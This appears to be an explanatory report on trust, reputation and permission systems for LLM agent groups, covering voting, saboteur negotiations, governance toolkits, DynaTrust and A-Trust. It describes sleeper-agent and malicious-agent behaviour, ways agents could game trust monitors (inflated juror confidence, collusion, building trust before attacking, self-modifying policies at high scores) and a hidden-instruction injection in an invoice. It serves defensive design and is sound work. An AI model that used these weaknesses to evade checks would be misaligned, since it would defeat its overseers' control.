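Almost all of weighted voting's advantage came from one benchmark of difficult reasoning problems. One peer was right on 29% of those problems and the other two on 11% and 13%, so the two weaker peers often outvoted the stronger one when votes counted equally. On SuperGLUE, a large set of language questions, the majority vote beat steering with every central model.

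After each question, Σ-Mem also learns whether each peer was right, including the peers it didn't choose. A usually learns only about the contractor it hired, so to get the same evidence it would have to give some jobs to contractors it wouldn't otherwise choose. Feng and colleagues varied the share of questions for which they revealed the correct answer from 5% to 100%, and accuracy rose with that share.

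### Votes and shared mistakes

Instead of choosing one agent, A can ask several and give more weight to those with better records. If the agents make mistakes independently and the question has a yes-or-no answer, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability *p* is

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

B, at 0.86, gets a weight of 1.85. An agent at 0.60 gets 0.41, so it would take five such agents to outvote B. An agent that is right half the time gets no weight.

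Language models' mistakes are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. A panel of *k* judges carries about as much information as this many independent ones:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, so together they were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A panel of independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

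Weighting votes by accuracy or by another established method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, even when Kohli gave both methods the correct answers. A good trust record, which can show that one judge is better than another, can't supply evidence that none of the judges has.

A vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but majority voting provided no way to identify which one.

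#### When every agent is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that any method that picks one of the agents' answers fails when all of them are wrong. If they are all wrong on a share β of questions (not the β of the phone formula), no way of choosing an agent or weighting votes can give the right answer on more than 1 − β of the questions.

To find this limit, A needs to log the whole group's results on each question, because a table of which pairs fail together is not enough. Suppose each of three agents is wrong half the time, and any two of them are wrong together on a quarter of questions. These rates could arise if either exactly one agent or all three were wrong on every question, in which case all three would fail together on a quarter of questions. The same rates could also arise if either no agents or exactly two were wrong on every question,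 in which case the three would never fail together.

In a test of 67 models, Chen found that none of them solved 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no method of selecting among them could score above 94.8%. Getting near such a limit is also hard. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the best one answered 92.3% of a mixed set of questions correctly, and choosing the right model for each question would have raised this to 96.7%. None of four routers closed more than 9% of that gap. One of them, a language model that read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the same model, the best one overall, for every question.

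#### Choosing a second checker

A common precaution is to have a model from another company check the first one's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than expected. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

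Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will then accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that rate to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each checker's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 models, using small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families were less correlated than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both members accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% against 8.4%). A should therefore look at a second checker's accuracy at least as closely as at who made it.

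Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

A can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It asks both checkers whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. But the test misses the mistake if both reject the first claim and accept the second.

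### TASMAN

Even an accurate score is useless if the agent reading it doesn't know how to use it. Sarker and colleagues studied this problem with TASMAN, the series of 20 negotiations with a secret saboteur mentioned earlier. The five parties include a delivery company, a city transport department and an aviation safety board.

In each game, the five parties must settle five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. They take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passes if four of the five parties accept it. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum score it should accept. Every game has at least seven deals that satisfy all four honest parties, so they can always reach agreement without the saboteur.

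After each game, the honest agents update their trust in the others using one of the three methods described earlier: the Beta method, a rubric of five set measures, or free-form scoring by the model's own criteria. An agent carries only these scores into the next game.

Sarker and colleagues focused on Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in their reasoning modes. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini in reasoning mode reached agreement in over 94% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. Models without reasoning often accepted deals below their own minimum.

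#### Finding the saboteur

By the fifth game, honest agents ranked the saboteur last in 82.5% to 100% of assessments in the main setting, depending on the model and method. Over all 20 games, free-form scoring was the best method for Gemini, at about 98%, and the worst for Grok, at 75% to 89%. The rubric was the best for Grok and the worst for Gemini. The Beta method came second for both but stayed above 89% throughout, so it is the safest choice for an untested model.

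#### Using the scores

Some agents received only their scores and a definition of trust. Others also received guidance on using the scores, which was to take an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties, doubt the motives behind a distrusted party's offer, and stop seeking a vote they would never win. The table shows the share of games that ended in agreement, out of 200 per condition. "Two hard" means that two of the four honest agents had instructions to bargain hard, and "one hard" means that one did.

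| Condition | Grok, two hard | Grok, one hard | Gemini, two hard | Gemini, one hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Beta, scores only | 45.5% | 35.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% |
| Rubric, scores only | 41.0% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 43.0% |
| Free-form, scores only | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Beta, with guidance | 50.5% | 68.5% | 50.5% | 46.0% |
| Rubric, with guidance | 52.0% | 58.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
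| Free-form, with guidance | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, with guidance | 36.5% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Random scores, with guidance | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |

Scores alone did not significantly raise agreement for either model. With guidance, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 points higher than with no trust scores. Gemini's largest gain with guidance was 16 points, for free-form scoring with one hard bargainer, but scores alone had raised its rate by 12 points in that setting. With two hard bargainers, guidance made no clear difference to Gemini's rate.

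The last two rows of the table show results from tests of whether the guidance would work without real information. In the first, every score was 0.5, so agents had the same guidance but could not tell their counterparts apart. Agreement fell by 5 to 5.5 points in three of the four settings. In the second, agents received new random scores before each game, to test whether any difference between counterparts would be enough. None of the resulting changes was statistically clear.

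However, Grok's results with one hard bargainer rose 10 points when the scores were random, which may be chance or may mean that the advice alone helped a little. Comparison with random scores is therefore the fairer measure of what the information added in that case. By that measure, it added 13 points with free-form scoring and only 2.5 with the rubric.

Guidance could have helped agents score one another more accurately as well as use the scores better. To separate the two effects, Sarker and colleagues ran a third control, in which agents with guidance received scores that Grok agents had formed without it. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 30.5 points for the Beta method, 28 for the rubric and 16.5 for free-form scoring. The average gain of 25 points was almost the same as when guided agents formed their own scores, so nearly all the improvement in that setting came from using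 the scores better. With two hard bargainers, agreement rose by 3.5 to 8 points, too little to rule out chance.

The researchers call the unused value the trust–agreement gap, which is the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its scores under the best possible instructions and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every instruction, so an experiment can only establish a minimum size for the gap. For Grok with Beta scores and one hard bargainer, the gap was at least 30.5 percentage points, or nearly half of the games that had failed. The guidance revealed no gap for Gemini, but different instructions might.

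#### Why the deals failed

Most failed games came within one vote of a deal. Because the saboteur nearly always rejected, one rejection by an honest party was enough to block a deal. With two hard bargainers, around 90% of the failed games among Gemini agents with trust scores included a deal that all four honest parties could have accepted, but that one hard bargainer rejected along with the saboteur. That bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome. Some agents wrongly reasoned that the deal would fail however they voted.

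A program could work this out for them. If trust in one party is very low, the program can tell every other voter that its rejection will probably defeat the deal.

Weighting the votes by trust would be of limited help. Suppose the group gave each honest party a weight of 0.78 and the saboteur 0.45, close to the Beta method's averages. Three honest parties would then hold 66% of the total weight, so one holdout could still block a deal under the 80% requirement. If the group lowered the requirement enough to get past the holdout, three parties could also overrule two honest ones whenever the group had misjudged somebody.

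The experiments had only one saboteur, and the researchers wrote the guidance for this kind of game. Agents using free-form scores and guidance identified the saboteur less often when it ran on Grok (89% to 96% of assessments) than when it ran on Gemini (97% to 99%).

### Leaders and their rivals

A group can also use scores to decide who assigns the work. Totalling invoices and managing a team are different tasks, so the agent with the best invoice record may not be the best leader. A more relevant record would compare the group's results under each leader with its usual results on projects of similar difficulty. To build that record, the group has to let several agents lead. Otherwise only the current leader will have a record, just as A had evidence only about B when it hired nobody else.

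A leader also has more control over the evidence than a contractor like B. Suppose a leader and its rival each succeed at 95% of easy jobs and 60% of hard ones. If the leader keeps 20 easy jobs and gives the rival 20 hard ones, its expected Beta score is 0.91 and the rival's is 0.59. Every entry is true, so signatures and outside checks of the results would not reveal that the gap comes from how the leader assigned the jobs.

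Recording each job's difficulty helps, as long as the leader doesn't rate it. The group could also have a program assign one job in five at random, and compare candidates for leader only on those jobs. The leader and its rival would then face the same mix of work and should get similar scores, though collecting enough jobs would take longer.

The leader can also suppress results. Xia and Wang note that an agent passing on records may withhold some of them, even if an outside program has verified each one. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, every agent chooses partners from its own reputation table and relies mainly on its own observations, so no leader can rewrite the whole group's evidence. But a leader that assigns partners can still keep a rival away from the agents whose good opinion the rival needs. Fixed terms limit how long this can go on, because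 the next leader will assign the work differently, but they also force the group to replace good leaders.

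## Changing what an agent is permitted to do

A permission lets an agent take an action, use a resource or spend up to a limit. Contractor B may need permission to read agent A's files, write to A's ledger or pay A's suppliers. Agent A can grant each permission separately, so it doesn't have to choose between trusting B with everything and not hiring it.

### Levels of access

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a proposed system for running agents inside a company, has four levels of access:

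- Shadow: the agent drafts actions but never carries them out.
- Assist: a person approves each draft before the agent acts on it.
- Autonomous-sampled: the agent acts alone, and a person checks a sample of its actions.
- Full: the agent acts freely, subject to a later audit.

An agent has a separate level for each skill. On the same call, a sales agent can assess leads at the full level but be limited to drafting contract terms. Some actions, such as legal commitments, hiring decisions and large refunds, stay restricted however well the agent does elsewhere. Language models cannot write to the field that holds the level, and every change appears in the version history.

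The lower levels also let A gather evidence about how B would handle payments before B is allowed to make them. B's invoice work is weak evidence of this, which is why *AgentReputation* keeps a separate history for each type of work. Payment drafts provide more relevant evidence at little risk, but A needs many of them. An agent that makes a mistake in one draft out of 50 has a 67% chance of producing 20 flawless drafts in a row, and a 13% chance of producing 100.

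*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) gives each capability, such as a tool or a write action, its own trust threshold. It recalculates every grant at each step, so an agent loses access as soon as its trust falls too low. The agent needs a high enough overall score and must meet a minimum for each component that the capability requires, so good results in one component can't make up for poor security.

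*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) bases the trust an action requires on the highest of three risks: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. Permanently deleting public data is therefore a high-risk action, even though the data is not confidential.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. Identity can also limit an agent's permissions. Under Hood's draft, an agent whose organisation has not proved its identity can only query documents and knowledge bases, whatever the agent's score, unless it holds a separate certificate.

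### Separate lines for promotion and demotion

Suppose A lets B write to the ledger whenever B's score is at least 0.80. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, B might have a good count of 9, a bad count of 1 and a score of 0.83. One failure lowers the score to 0.76, and B needs three successes to return to 0.80. If B fails one job in ten, it will keep losing and regaining access even though its failure rate stays the same.

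A can prevent this by promoting agents at 0.80 and demoting them only below 0.70. B then keeps its access after one failure. Two failures in a row lower its score to 0.69, so it loses access and needs seven successes to regain it. The gap between the two thresholds should be larger than the effect of a single ordinary failure. With this forgetting factor, one failure lowers the score of an agent with a long record by at most about 0.08. But one failure would lower the score of an agent with only four jobs, all successful, from 0.82 to 0.67 and end its access, so A should also require a minimum number of jobs before promotion.

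*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies such a rule for agents already at work. The drawback is that two agents with a score of 0.75 can have different permissions, depending on whether they were last above 0.80 or below 0.70. An earlier study from the same project introduced a measure of how much an agent's authority depends on its history in this way. Tomašev and colleagues propose other ways to prevent rapid switching, such as a waiting period before an agent can bid for a task again.

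Promotion and demotion can also differ in who decides. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), promotion requires evidence of competence in the skill and a recorded human decision, while demotion is automatic when quality falls. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026) recommends allowing autonomous use of a skill after repeated reliable runs and withdrawing it after one safety violation. Demotion after a single failure suits clear violations better than ordinary errors, although it does much less harm than dismissal if it only sends B back to drafting.

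*AGENTCAP* (2026) combines a trust score with a check on every call an agent makes. The score starts at 0.8. Each anomaly, including an attempt that the check blocks, removes 30% of the score, and each normal outcome raises it by 1% of the gap between it and 1. Two anomalies in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.39, and the agent loses its write access. A third lowers it to 0.27 and confines the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage.

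Recovery is slow: an agent at the starting score needs 79 normal outcomes to make up for one anomaly. An honest agent that triggers an anomaly on 5% of its actions would average a score of about 0.39 and spend much of its time without write access. Across 23 settings of the rule, agents entered the sandbox after 1 to 10 anomalies, so how forgiving the system is depends largely on the settings.

### How much to entrust to an agent

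A can estimate a spending limit by comparing what B's owner could gain from abuse with what B's good standing is worth. Suppose good standing brings the owner *v* in extra profit per period, and a dollar next period is worth *d* dollars to the owner today. If A detects an abuse and permanently ends B's good standing, the owner loses

*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If A detects abuse with probability *q*, the owner has no reason to abuse the permission as long as

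gain from one abuse < *q* × *dv* ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *v* at $10, *d* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.5, the limit is $45. If B could take $500 without supervision, its reputation would not be worth enough to keep its owner honest.

Whitewashing, where the owner returns under a new name, lowers the limit. If the owner can rebuild the same standing in *n* periods, it loses only *n* periods of extra profit, so the limit is multiplied by 1 − *d*ⁿ.

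| Time needed to rebuild good standing | Limit |
|---|---|
| Impossible | $45.00 |
| 20 periods | $39.53 |
| 5 periods | $18.43 |
| 1 period | $4.50 |
| None | $0 |

A $20 fee for the new identity would add $9 to any of the last four limits if the owner pays it in the next period. Gatta and colleagues point out that misconduct can also lead to legal liability or exclusion, which would raise the limit in the same way.

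Newcomers have even less to lose. Suppose a new agent gets none of the benefits of good standing during a five-period probation, and has to restart probation if A catches it cheating. In the first period, being caught only delays those benefits by one period, so the limit is $2.95. By the fifth period, the limit is $18.43. Raising an agent's spending limit during probation is therefore justified even if A learns nothing new about the agent's ability.

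Under the formula, the limit also falls when A checks B less often. If A moves B to the autonomous-sampled level, checks one action in ten, and has no other way to detect abuse, *q* falls to 0.1 and the limit drops from $45 to $9. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents with a high reputation both higher spending caps and less oversight. Each of these makes the other riskier, unless good standing has also become much more valuable. A could raise B's limit or check B less often, but should be wary of doing both.

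The calculation applies only to an owner who weighs future profits. The limit is zero for an owner about to leave the market, and an agent under an intruder's control may ignore its owner's interests entirely. A therefore also needs a limit based on how large a loss it can bear.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that intercepts agents' actions before they run and scores the agents from 0 to 1,000. A week later, mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft blog, described four "rings" of access modelled on the privilege levels in computer processors:

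| Ring | Score | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | The full system, including its policies |
| 1 | 700 to 899 | Coordination of other agents and more powerful tools |
| 2 | 400 to 699 | Standard tools within an assigned scope |
| 3 | Below 400 | Reading only, in a sandbox |

Operators can change the rings and thresholds. Each ring also limits running time, memory and the number of requests. If more than 1% of an agent's actions break policy, the toolkit restricts the agent until it recovers. Whether an agent exceeds that limit depends on how many actions the toolkit counts. For example, an agent that breaks policy 0.5% of the time has a 9% chance of exceeding 1% in any 100 actions.

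The post puts new agents in Ring 3. But in Microsoft's *Tutorial 17 — Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, new agents start with a score of 500, which would put them in Ring 2. An operator needs to check which rule its installation follows.

The tutorial's score has five components, and security counts for a quarter of the total. If the total is a plain weighted average, as the weights suggest, an agent with zero for security and full marks for everything else would score 750, enough for Ring 1. With half marks for everything else, it would score 375, still above the default threshold of 300 at which the toolkit revokes an agent. A separate minimum for security, as in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, would prevent both outcomes. The toolkit also checks individual actions, so a high score would not necessarily let a forbidden action through.

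Ring 0 is the most questionable part of the design because no score should let an agent modify the policies that restrict it, whatever the settings. In an example from AgentMesh, one of the toolkit's packages, a single compliant data export raises an agent's score from 820 to 838. At that rate, four more exports would take it past 900, where it could modify those policies. The tutorial also includes a sample rule that allows every action by agents scoring above 900 and takes priority over the rule restricting write access. mosiddi warns operators to review the sample settings before using them.

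Two other features can lower an agent's score even if it has done nothing wrong. The first is inactivity. In the tutorial's example, an inactive agent loses two points an hour, so its score would fall from 900 to 700 in just over four days. Jlassi and colleagues use a much slower rule, and a score of 0.9 takes 30 days to fall to 0.7. The second is that, in the tutorial, an agent's partners share its penalties. When one agent loses 50 points for an unauthorised call, another that has dealt with it loses 7.5. This may expose a group that works together, but it also lets a malicious agent lower honest agents' scores by dealing with them before it misbehaves.

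The toolkit remains unfinished, and version 4.0.0 of AgentMesh, its Rust package, is still labeled "public preview". The post by mosiddi explains how the rings work but reports no results from using them, so it is not evidence that earned permissions prevent harm.

### DynaTrust

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust, a system that can automatically remove an agent from a group and replace it. It is a defence against sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular trigger appears and then act maliciously.

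When one agent sends another an instruction, a small model checks it first. If the instruction is clearly harmless, it goes through. Otherwise DynaTrust forms a jury of trusted agents whose roles suit the subject. Each juror rates the risk and reports how confident it is, and its vote has this weight:

weight = trust in the juror × the juror's confidence

Suppose three jurors have trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and confidence of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. Their weights are 0.81, 0.48 and 0.45. If only the first juror considers the instruction harmful, its vote makes up 47% of the total weight, compared with 33% if all votes counted equally. A dishonest juror can increase its weight by claiming complete confidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a colluding group could pass its own instructions if it dominated the jury for a subject.

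The outcome then changes the sender's trust score, which starts at 1. DynaTrust uses a version of the Beta formula in which unsafe instructions count much more heavily than safe ones. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts all the sender's connections and replaces it with a copy that has the same role and abilities but not its memory.

#### Results

Li and colleagues ran DynaTrust in four multi-agent frameworks, with five language models in each. They used five ordinary programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark for every attack based on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

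| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The figures for blocked attacks exclude the about 7% that the underlying models refused without help. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7%.

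Without its trust history, DynaTrust's jury and other checks still blocked 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.6% of harmless tasks, averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model. With the history, DynaTrust blocked 92% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless tasks.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer. With one attack for every five harmless tasks, about 11% of DynaTrust's alarms would be false. With one attack in 1,000 tasks and the same error rates, about 96% would be false.

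The trust score was slow to remove an attacker. In a test of 100 turns that included 20 attacks, a malicious programming agent stayed in the group until turn 69, though the jury could block its individual instructions in the meantime. A long record of safe instructions slows isolation even when the penalty for unsafe ones is heavy. If each unsafe instruction counted five times and nothing expired, an agent with 60 safe instructions would need 29 unsafe ones before its score fell below 0.3.

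#### What a clean copy can fix

A copy without the old memory helps if the fault was in that memory, such as a malicious note the agent had saved. It doesn't help if the model itself has learned to misbehave in response to a trigger, because the copy has the same model. Li and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on language models whose deceptive behaviour survived safety training, which is a fault of this second kind.

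In DynaTrust's tests, by contrast, a separate model generated the malicious content, and the agents ran on ordinary commercial models. After the replacement at turn 69, the copy's score quickly reached about 0.95, and the system blocked another attack at turn 89. This result is encouraging for faults that come from outside the model, but it is not evidence about faults inside it.

A can look for the source of the fault by giving the copy the task that caused the trouble. If the copy fails with an empty memory, the fault is probably in the model, its instructions or its tools, and A should replace those. If the copy passes, the fault may have been in the memory, or the task may no longer contain the trigger. A should also record the incident against the model version. Otherwise the system itself does the whitewashing by giving each copy a clean record.

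### A-Trust

DynaTrust's jurors judge whether an instruction is harmful. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for signs of a faulty message inside the language model that receives it. When a model processes text, units called attention heads give different weights to different words. The researchers collected or generated more than 20,000 messages, each either sound or faulty in exactly one of six ways: false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. Faulty messages produced different patterns of attention, and the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise each fault.

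The six resulting probabilities make up A-Trust. The researchers' trust management system blocks a message if any probability exceeds its threshold. Factual accuracy was the hardest to judge. The classifier caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of messages without a factual error, so the system sends uncertain cases to a second model that can search the web.

The system keeps a record of the scores and flags for each agent's messages. It removes an agent if more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 questions were flagged. Operators could choose a milder restriction or have a person review the record first.

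A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages in the main tests and flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. The table gives the results for four agents that could all message one another while answering physics questions. The first row shows the share of questions the attack made the group refuse, and the other rows show error rates.

| Condition | No defence | Message filter | Filter and removal of agents |
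|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages, to make the group refuse | 94.6% | 23.5% | 1.4% |
| Malicious changes to an agent's profile | 68.3% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| Errors inserted into an agent's messages | 74.5% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Misinformation | 63.9% | 46.8% | 46.4% |
| No attack | 39.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

The system removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. Removal nearly eliminated the first attack, but barely improved on the message filter against the other three. He et al. report that the system lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points when there is no attack, although their results include drops of up to 4.1 points.

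The threshold of 80% catches only agents that misbehave almost all the time. If half of an agent's messages were malicious, and A-Trust flagged 85% of those and 8% of the rest, it would flag a little under half of the agent's messages and never remove the agent. The short window has an advantage over DynaTrust's cumulative score, because an agent that turns bad can't rely on good conduct from long ago. He and colleagues discuss agents that build up trust before attacking, but did not test them.

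A-Trust also penalises bad writing, so A could remove an agent that gives correct answers in clumsy prose. An agent that lies fluently might still pass five of the six tests. A should therefore keep the six kinds of flag separate and remove agents only for the serious ones.

### Suspension, appeal and restoration

A suspension stops an agent from doing damage while someone investigates. Tomašev and colleagues propose a circuit breaker that cancels an agent's active permissions if its reputation drops suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. It would also cancel any permissions the agent has passed on to subcontractors, so they couldn't keep using its access.

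Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause damage. If B is stopped after recording an invoice as paid but before sending the money, the ledger is wrong. When a task fails, Microsoft's toolkit can run actions that reverse the earlier steps, starting with the most recent. This works for a ledger entry but not for an email that somebody has already read.

In the toolkit's tutorial, an agent goes into quarantine after 20 failed calls in a row, 10 attempts to use something it has no permission for, or more than 100 calls in a minute. The quarantine ends automatically after 15 minutes. A fixed time limit works for a temporary fault, such as an outage at a service the agent depends on. But an agent with a malicious instruction in its memory will be just as dangerous 15 minutes later, so A should make release after a security incident depend on a diagnosis.

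Because many alarms are false, suspended agents also need a way to appeal. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* proposes automatic arbitration. Agents sign records of their prompts, answers and tool use. In a dispute, a program retrieves the relevant records, checks that nobody has altered them and compares them with a list of rules. A smart contract then records the decision and changes the agent's permissions. It can also take some of the money the agent put up as a guarantee.

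This makes decisions fast and consistent, but a signed record can still be false. The architecture can also restrict an agent because a model predicts it will misbehave. An agent can't defend itself against a prediction by showing that it followed the rules, so such a restriction should be short and lead quickly to a check of the agent's actual work.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators and standards of evidence in advance, and allowing a period in which either side can cancel a high-value agreement. People can then correct a mistake, but they work much more slowly than agents. An honest contractor that normally does 100 jobs an hour would lose 2,400 jobs if it had to stop work during a one-day appeal. A could reduce the loss by letting it continue with harmless work.

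If the appeal succeeds, A should restore the agent's old permissions and add a correction to the log, so that the false accusation no longer lowers the agent's score. If the fault was real and the owner has fixed it, the agent should return with fewer permissions and earn back the rest.

An agent that has lost a permission needs opportunities to earn it back. In one mechanism tested by Ye and Steinhardt, a new agent has a reputation of 2/3 as a reporter of rule-breaking, just enough for its report alone to trigger an investigation. One false report lowers this to 1/2, and the agent then needs two accurate reports before it can trigger an investigation alone again. But a report counts as accurate only after an investigation, so the agent may have to wait until others report the same offender.

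### Earned access or a check on every action

The main objection to earned access is that good conduct with little at stake doesn't predict conduct with more at stake. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A record is also useful only after someone has observed the harm. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, argues that reputation alone is especially inadequate where payments are final and no operator can suspend an agent. It recommends spending caps, limits on the number of transactions, and circuit breakers triggered by unusually fast spending.

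The access an agent has earned can also let in content from strangers. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction meant for any agent that reads it, and B copies the text into its report to A. If A skips its checks on messages from B, the stranger's instruction reaches A with the same trust as B's own words. B has not lied, and A could not have detected the risk from B's record.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss the related "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent into misusing its valid permissions. In the SiliconANGLE guest column *Agents expose the limitations of trust* (2026), Renee Davis points out that a company can lack a complete record of how a chain of agents arrived at its final action even when every component in the chain is secure.

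A can protect itself by keeping the original source attached to any content that passes between agents, and trusting the content no more than its least trusted source. If B has a score of 0.95 and the supplier is a stranger at 0.5, A gives the copied text a score of 0.5. But agents combine and rewrite what they read, so after B has read one unknown web page, A may have to give everything B writes the lowest rating.

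A more reliable protection is least privilege, giving each agent only the access its current task requires. If B's task is to total invoices, it has no access to payments, so it can't make one even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so. The same rule applies when B hires a subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues would let B pass on only the part of its access that the subcontractor needs. In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent that can read and write can give another agent read-only access.

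A system can also check each action. For example, before a payment goes out, a program can compare the bank details with the supplier's verified ones, whoever requested the payment. *AGENTCAP* and Microsoft's toolkit combine such checks with trust scores, so an agent's reputation doesn't have to be the only protection.

Checking everything thoroughly is expensive, however, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that human review can become a bottleneck. Records can help A decide where to spend the effort. Suppose a thorough check costs 50 cents and catches 90% of faults. It is worthwhile if

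chance of a fault > $0.50 ÷ (0.9 × loss from a fault)

The table gives this break-even rate for losses of different sizes, and how many flawless jobs in a row A would need to see to be 95% confident that an agent's true fault rate is below that rate.

| Loss from a fault | Check if the fault rate is above | Flawless jobs needed to stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5.6% | 53 |
| $100 | 0.56% | 538 |
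| $5,000 | 0.011% | About 27,000 |

An agent can reasonably earn lighter checks on $10 jobs within a few weeks. Hardly any agent will have a long enough record to earn them on $5,000 payments, and even 27,000 honest small payments would be poor evidence that an agent will be honest with its first large one. A should therefore check every large payment, however good the agent's record is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends explicit approval from the agent's owner for high-value or irreversible transactions.

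## How records change the behaviour of the agents they describe

Agent A can restrict contractor B with checks and spending limits, but a record can also influence B's choices, because B's next client may read it. If A and B deal with each other often, B has a reason to treat A well even without a public record. In a market where B may never meet the same client twice, B benefits from treating A well only if other agents hear of it and treat B better as a result.

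In indirect reciprocity, agents help those known to have helped others. People behave this way in many experiments, according to *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (2015).

### The donation game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. Each round pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor can give up *c* points to give the recipient a larger number, *b*. If the donor refuses, neither agent's score changes. With *c* at 1 and *b* at 5, an agent that helps once and receives help once gains 4 points. But a donor that considers only the current round will always refuse.

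Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player an image score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when it refuses. A player with strategy *k* helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*. In one simulation of 100 players, more successful strategies left more offspring, and after 166 generations every player used *k* = 0.

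When the simulation included random mutations, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. If everyone cooperates, players that help unconditionally do as well as players that check scores, so they can spread by chance. Once few players check scores, those that never help can return. The same could happen in a market of mostly honest contractors, because checking records takes effort and seldom changes a decision there.

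A simplified version of the model shows how widely records must be known. Suppose a score reflects only a player's last action, and each player knows another's score with probability *q*. Refusing saves *c* now, but it costs the player *b* with probability *q* the next time it needs help. Cooperation can be stable only if

*q* > *c*/*b*

If the recipient gains five times what the helper gives up (*b* = 5, *c* = 1), more than a fifth of potential partners must know a player's score to sustain cooperation. This is harder to achieve in a large group. When about ten players observed each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

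### Justified refusals

Image scoring lowers an agent's score when it refuses to help a cheat. Suppose contractor D has refused to help somebody and has a score of −1, while A and B have scores of 0 and both use *k* = 0. When B meets D, its strategy requires it to refuse, so its score falls to −1. A then meets B and refuses for the same reason, so A's score also falls to −1. B could have kept its score by helping D, but that would have rewarded the cheat.

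A standing rule excuses an agent for refusing to help a recipient in bad standing. B's refusal to help D therefore doesn't damage B's reputation, so A helps B when they meet. A loses 1 and B gains 5, whereas both would have received 0 under image scoring.

The table shows how image scoring, in its simplified form, and two rules that take the recipient's standing into account judge a donor.

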